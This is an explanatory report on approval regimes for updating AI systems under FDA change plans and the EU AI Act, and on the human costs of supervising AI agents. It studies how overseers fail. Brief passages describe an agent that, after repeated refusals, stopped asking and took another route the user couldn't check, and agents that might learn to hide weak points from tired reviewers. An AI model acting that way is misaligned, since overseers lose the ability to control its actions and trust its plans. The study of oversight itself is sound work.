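Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IMVARIA, describes an update made under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If nobody has measured lung capacity, version 1 handles the case alone.

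IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared (of 217) | 188 | 191 |

The test required evidence that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse on each measure. Version 2 passed easily, since the plausible range for the difference in the share of patients identified ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. The result is good evidence that the update did little harm, but weak evidence that it helped, because the range includes zero.

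The developers did not train version 2 on these patients, but they already knew how version 1 had performed on them. A plan approved years earlier may not stop a maker from reusing the same patients to test every later version, and that reuse would make the results less reliable.

### Few makers use such plans

Of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a news report on *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). The first of these 43 came in the third quarter of 2023, but the FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December 2024, so many of the makers applied before they knew exactly what the FDA wanted.

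About 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues think unidentified barriers are keeping makers away from such plans. The count doesn't show how many makers have used their plan to change anything.

### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider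 does this itself for most Annex III uses, but the assessment of a medical device usually involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check products.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider had already decided on them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This works much like the FDA's plan.

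Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description has to be. Until official standards settle the matter, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. Even an improvement could then require a new assessment, so a provider might do better to document an acceptable range of performance than a single figure.

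Khan and Saeed also describe a hospital triage system built on another company's language model. That company retrains its model, and the triage system starts ranking patients differently although the hospital has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed would treat this as a substantial modification and have the hospital return to the last validated version until someone has reassessed the system. The hospital can do that only if the other company still offers the old model, which is a good reason to include continued access in the contract.

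### Systems that learn from their own effects

Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from.

Suppose a hiring system receives 100 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups. It shortlists 60 from the first group and 40 from the second, and recruiters hire half of each shortlist. If the developer retrains the system on all 200 applicants and counts each hire as a success, the success rates in the training data are 30% and 20%. The next version then learns to rate the first group higher, even though the recruiters treated the groups alike.

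A recruiter who approves every hire won't notice, because the applicants the system rejects never reach the shortlist. The developer could train only on people the recruiters saw, or occasionally shortlist applicants the system would have rejected. Article 15 lets the provider choose the remedy.

### What Article 14 asks of people

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. None of this requires a person to approve each decision or each change to the system.

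The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a watch list. *Article 14* forbids the user to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so some of the uses with the most serious consequences can be exempt.

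The word "separately" matters because the benefit of a second check depends on whether the two checkers' errors are independent. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second checker confirms half of the false matches that the first wrongly confirmed, both will confirm 10%. The rule also causes more true matches to be rejected. Two independent checkers who each confirm 90% of true matches will both confirm only 81%.

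### When the duties start

An amendment has postponed all these duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Providers have more time, but they still lack the standards that might explain how to describe a future change.

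According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, systems already on the market before these dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone, and it raises the question of whether months of gradual learning can add up to a significant design change.

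The amendment also allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law protects people equally well. The rules for medical devices could therefore still change before 2028.

### The two regimes compared

| | FDA change plan | AI Act, Article 43(4) | AI Act, two-person check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone approves | A device and a list of future changes | A system, including changes fixed in advance | One identification |
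| Who approves | The FDA, then the maker for each change | The provider itself for most Annex III uses, usually with a notified body for medical devices | Two competent people |
| Evidence | Test methods and pass marks, then results that the maker keeps on file | Technical documentation, with the level of detail unsettled | Whatever each person can check separately |
| What needs a new approval | A significant change outside the plan, or made in a different way | A substantial modification | Every further identification |

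Both laws allow someone to approve a change before it is made. This prevents a maker from choosing a convenient pass mark after seeing the results. But the approver has to judge a test without knowing what it will miss, and the test can go out of date while the plan remains valid. When a maker next applies, the FDA expects a summary of the changes made under the plan but doesn't intend to review their adequacy again.

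The regimes differ most in who approves a change. An outside agency examines the FDA plan, while the provider of a hiring system generally decides for itself whether its documentation covers a change. Nobody else has to review the change before release, even if the provider's assessment is wrong.

An agent that writes its own skills would be hard to fit into either regime, because nobody can list those skills in advance. A plan could instead specify which parts of the agent may change, which tests every new skill must pass and which tools no skill may use. The FDA's suggested limits on automatic updates come closest to this, but the agency's examples are narrow models that read scans or monitor patients, and an agent with broad tools would need far more tests.

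### The attentive overseer

Article 14 relies on overseers being far more attentive than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the planted dangerous commands. Legal scholars doubt that making people aware of automation bias is enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty is hard to enforce. Proving that automation bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. Suppose that in a controlled test, overseers miss 20 of 100 planted errors when they see the system's advice and 12 when they don't. The advice probably caused about eight extra misses, but the test can't identify which eight, so a person harmed by one of the 20 still can't prove the cause. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research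 on how people work with AI, and they ask whether the law should regulate automation bias itself.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* argues that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover effective oversight. An inspector can quickly confirm that a manual warns about automation bias, but needs an experiment to find out whether staff resist it, and a new experiment whenever the system has changed enough to make different mistakes.

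The assumption that a person is paying attention also affects which systems the law covers. A maker may try to avoid regulation as a medical device by describing its software as advisory, with a doctor making every decision. Khan and Saeed note that clinicians often rely on AI scores even when the decision is formally theirs. They would therefore classify software by its foreseeable influence on decisions about individual patients, as well as by the maker's description.

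Official texts address these criticisms only in part. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, but competent people also miss rare errors. The 2026 amendment relaxed companies' separate, general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, because lawmakers found the stricter duty too burdensome, especially for small firms.

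The FDA's guidance on change plans depends less on the user's attention. It lists questions for the maker, including how the maker will track wrong diagnoses, how it will notice a drop in performance for one group of patients, and whether it has criteria for restoring an earlier version. A maker with good answers can discover a harmful update even if every doctor trusted it, but only after some patients have received wrong results.

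## Surveys, interviews and accident inquiries: what oversight costs people

Supervising an agent takes time, interrupts other work and tires people. Over months, it may also erode the skills they need to judge what the agent does. Some of the people who supply ground truth spend their days reading violent or abusive material. When an agent causes harm, the person assigned to supervise it may be blamed. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, interviews and accident inquiries, which are better for identifying these problems than for measuring them.

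### Time and interruption

In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The article gives no dates for the rise. Some sessions are also much longer than others, so these figures don't measure the share of working hours spent managing agents.

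By August, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour a person worked. Even nontechnical employees would have needed about half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so many of them probably don't read it all.

Agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. In a one-hour session, that is 48 minutes of waiting and 12 of work, so doubling the agent's speed would save six minutes, while halving the person's response time would save 24. A company that wants more output therefore has a strong reason to hurry its reviewers or do without them. But the 80% doesn't measure how hard people work, since an agent also waits while its user is at lunch or busy with another agent.

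The article's title is one employee's description of the job. Returning to other work can take much longer than answering an agent's question. If somebody supervises six agents and each sends a question every half hour, that person gets 12 questions an hour. At nine seconds per answer, roughly the pace in Yan's experiment, answering them takes less than two minutes. If returning to other work takes two minutes each time (an assumed figure), that adds another 24 minutes. Hoque and colleagues included this switching time in their formula for the burden on a person supervising robots, but a log of permission prompts would not show it.

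Anthropic's median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of that comes from the company's growth, though Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a 16% rise even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic, so these figures may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic found that Claude Code users in general average 20 hours a week in the tool, but this average doesn't separate supervising the agent from working with it.

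### Why people keep approving

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. Fourteen used AI assistants daily, and 13 worked for large companies. They grouped the answers into themes, and the last two interviews added no new ones. They then turned the main themes into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The permission questions went only to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

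| What respondents said about permission prompts | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The interviews suggest why people approve without reading. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, saying there were too many to go through. Another said that clicking something every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of being faster. A third described having three hours to deliver some code and letting the agent generate it, then checking that it worked and shipping it unread. Some people also relax, sometimes sensibly, because the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment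 where it can do little damage.

Few of these reasons involve misunderstanding the prompt, so clearer wording would help only some of the time. Someone with three hours left may not read even a well-written prompt.

People's accounts of their own care are less reliable than the reasons they give. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, yet fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands while also doing coding work. Salerno and colleagues think more than a third have probably become less careful. They recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

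Their findings matter for agents that learn from approvals. Some proposed permission systems predict what a user will allow from past approvals. An airline employee who approves 40 cancellations in a busy afternoon may only want to clear the queue, but such a system could infer that she no longer wants the agent to ask. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated clicks on "allow" should not, by themselves, count as evidence of a lasting preference.

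Refusing an agent's requests can also cause problems. One interviewee turned down several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and took another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, which would at least spare them from having to refuse the same request in different forms.

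### Mental strain

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Of those who used AI at work, 14% (at most 208 people) reported "AI brain fry", which the researchers define as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. These workers reported 33% higher decision fatigue and were more likely to make mistakes, according to Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026). The 33% refers to how tired of deciding people felt, not to how many bad decisions they made.

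Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. But according to BCG's summary of the research, workers can avoid emotional exhaustion when AI takes over repetitive tasks and leaves them time for creative ones. An airline employee, for example, might be glad to stop retyping passenger details but still be worn out by checking what four agents had typed.

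The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People who supervise several agents may already have more demanding jobs, and tired people may remember more mistakes. The definition of brain fry also includes its cause, so anyone who reports it is judging why they are tired as well as how tired they are. A company could get better evidence by randomly varying how many agents each person supervises for a few weeks, then counting errors instead of asking about them.

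### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described how operators gradually lose their skill when their work is automated. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that operators maintain through practice, but the machine now does the work that gave them that practice. An operator who hasn't been running the plant also needs time to work out what state it is in, and there may not be enough time in an emergency.

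Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned from running it by hand, but later operators won't have those skills. She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't possible.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma,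 a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study can't prove that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The centres also got busier, with total examinations, including those done with AI, rising from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. A lower detection rate also doesn't necessarily mean that doctors lost skill. Doctors who were used to seeing a box around each growth might have searched less carefully on days without it, and a reminder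 could fix that faster than retraining.

Three months is also very little time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so a change of habit is at least as plausible. A better test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and measure unaided detection at all of them for several years.

In software, the loss of skill has so far been worried about more than measured. In an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic noted that more capable AI raises questions about maintaining technical expertise. Its 2026 study shows fewer beginners joining. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, junior staff fell from 21% of the technical departments in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of technical hires to 9%. Companies cut junior hiring for many reasons, so this isn't evidence of lost skill. But it does mean that fewer people are learning by hand the work they may later have to supervise, as Bainbridge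 predicted.

A change gate may have the same problem. The head of an airline's refunds desk can judge a new cancellation rule because she has handled thousands of refunds. If the agent takes over nearly all refunds, her successor will know them mainly from test reports.

### The people who supply the labels

Some of the heaviest burdens of oversight fall on people who never see the finished agent. Developers often hire contractors to label training data, and training a model to filter out abusive text requires someone to read examples of it.

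In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* on workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI through an outsourcing company, Sama, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. Workers told Perrigo that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. All four workers he interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

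Later reports show that poor conditions persist and also exist outside Kenya. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for about 29 paid hours a week, or less than $23,000 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The labour-rights organisation Equidem interviewed labellers and content moderators in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), and many described anxiety, depression or other psychological harm.

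These sources establish that some workers suffer serious harm, but not how many. A union's survey may attract people with grievances, and a worker who left the job unharmed has little reason to contact a journalist. But confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking.

Developers have their own reason to care about this, because exhaustion or distress may lead workers to make the same labelling errors, which hiring more people doesn't remove. A worker with two minutes per passage also has no time to write down the reasons that make a correction useful. An airline's staff are unlikely to face anything as bad, though whoever marks its complaints will read many insults and some accounts of bereavement.

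### Who takes the blame

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change, the system discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. When it detected the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added that delay to prevent needless emergency stops. It alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted collision avoidance during automated driving.

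Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to keep them from growing complacent. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

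Only Vasquez faced legal consequences. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in 2020 they charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described the general pattern, which she set out in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand, a skill that automation had given them little chance to practise.

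Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had almost no control in the last fifth of a second, but she had a good deal earlier, when she chose to look at her phone. But lapses like hers were foreseeable. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people can't be expected to watch a machine that almost never fails, and Uber had recordings that would have shown operators failing to watch.

Permission prompts can create the same arrangement on a smaller scale. If people miss most dangerous commands, requiring a click for each command adds little safety but gives the company a record of who approved it. An airline could make its records fairer by noting how long the approver had, what evidence they saw and who chose the tests. Then, if a bad rule passes a test that measured the wrong thing, investigators can start with the test.

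### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect several of these costs in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that users have to do their own task while checking an agent that produces more text than anyone can read, and that repeated approvals encourage quick, habitual judgements instead of slow, careful ones. They also argue that, over time, users practise less of the underlying work and become worse at judging it.

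Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train an agent on people's approvals, it may learn to produce whatever tired people approve. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an alert reviewer approves 90% of plans in which the agent discloses weak points and 40% of plans in which it hides them. Late in the day, when the same reviewer is tired of reading about weak points, those rates change to 75% and 85%. Training on the morning's decisions would teach the agent to disclose weak points, but training on the late ones would teach it to hide them. The smoother plans would then make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and don't report an agent in which it has happened.

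Their remedies cover both the design of agents and the organisation of work.

| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction before a decision | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's |
| Choice of what needs approval | The agent finishes a set of related edits and presents them together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors, or an alert when reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same |
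| Training | Regular work on the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts |
| Design of the role | Reviewers who don't profit from approval and have no output targets |

They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance. Other remedies take time from the work. If everyone on a refunds desk spends half a day a week handling cases without the agent, the desk loses 10% of its capacity.

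One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as part of a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. These points show that adapting is harder, but not that people will fail to do it. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often, which looks like at least some adaptation.

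The argument is more convincing about tired and hurried reviewers than about permanent loss of ability. Much of the evidence cited for weakened thinking comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, without an agent to supervise. Nobody has followed a group of agent supervisors for long enough to see whether their judgement declines. The remedies come from separate lines of research, and their combined effect on agent supervisors is unknown.

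### Fewer requests or better overseers

Another response is to ask people for approval less often. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if they need fewer approvals, but others reach a similar position without discussing approval fatigue.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, treat human judgement as a scarce resource in software development, to be used only where nothing else will do. A test can check a program against its written requirements, but only people can say whether those requirements match what they want, and they often can't tell until they see a result. In one of the paper's examples, somebody realises that large refunds need human approval only when an agent has already processed its first four-figure refund.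 More AI reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped, because they would have worked from the same incomplete requirements.

An automated check could save staff time while giving them longer on each decision. As a rough example, suppose an airline's staff answer 2,000 prompts a day, two of them dangerous, at nine seconds each. That takes five hours. If the check settles all but 40 and passes on both dangerous ones, staff can spend four minutes on each request and finish in two hours and 40 minutes. One request in 20 is now dangerous instead of one in 1,000, which should also help staff catch them, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

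The calculation depends on the check forwarding the dangerous requests to staff, because they will never see the ones it wrongly allows. Yan's experiment also suggests that fewer prompts may do little unless people use the extra time.

Fewer requests also make Bainbridge's problem worse. Staff who see only the 40 strangest cases each day become less familiar with ordinary ones, and so less able to recognise a strange one. An airline that filters its requests heavily therefore needs more unaided practice, one of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose. They also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it, which overlaps with the case for fewer requests. Better-chosen requests do nothing to preserve skill, but they look like the stronger remedy for wasted time and interruptions, since even a rested expert can't read 2,000 prompts properly.

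Nobody has compared the two approaches directly. A large airline could do so by giving half its reviewers filtered requests and the other half every request, with breaks and regular unaided work. It would plant the same dangerous requests among both groups' requests and count any that the filter stopped or let through. It would also measure how well each group handled refunds with the agent switched off after six months.
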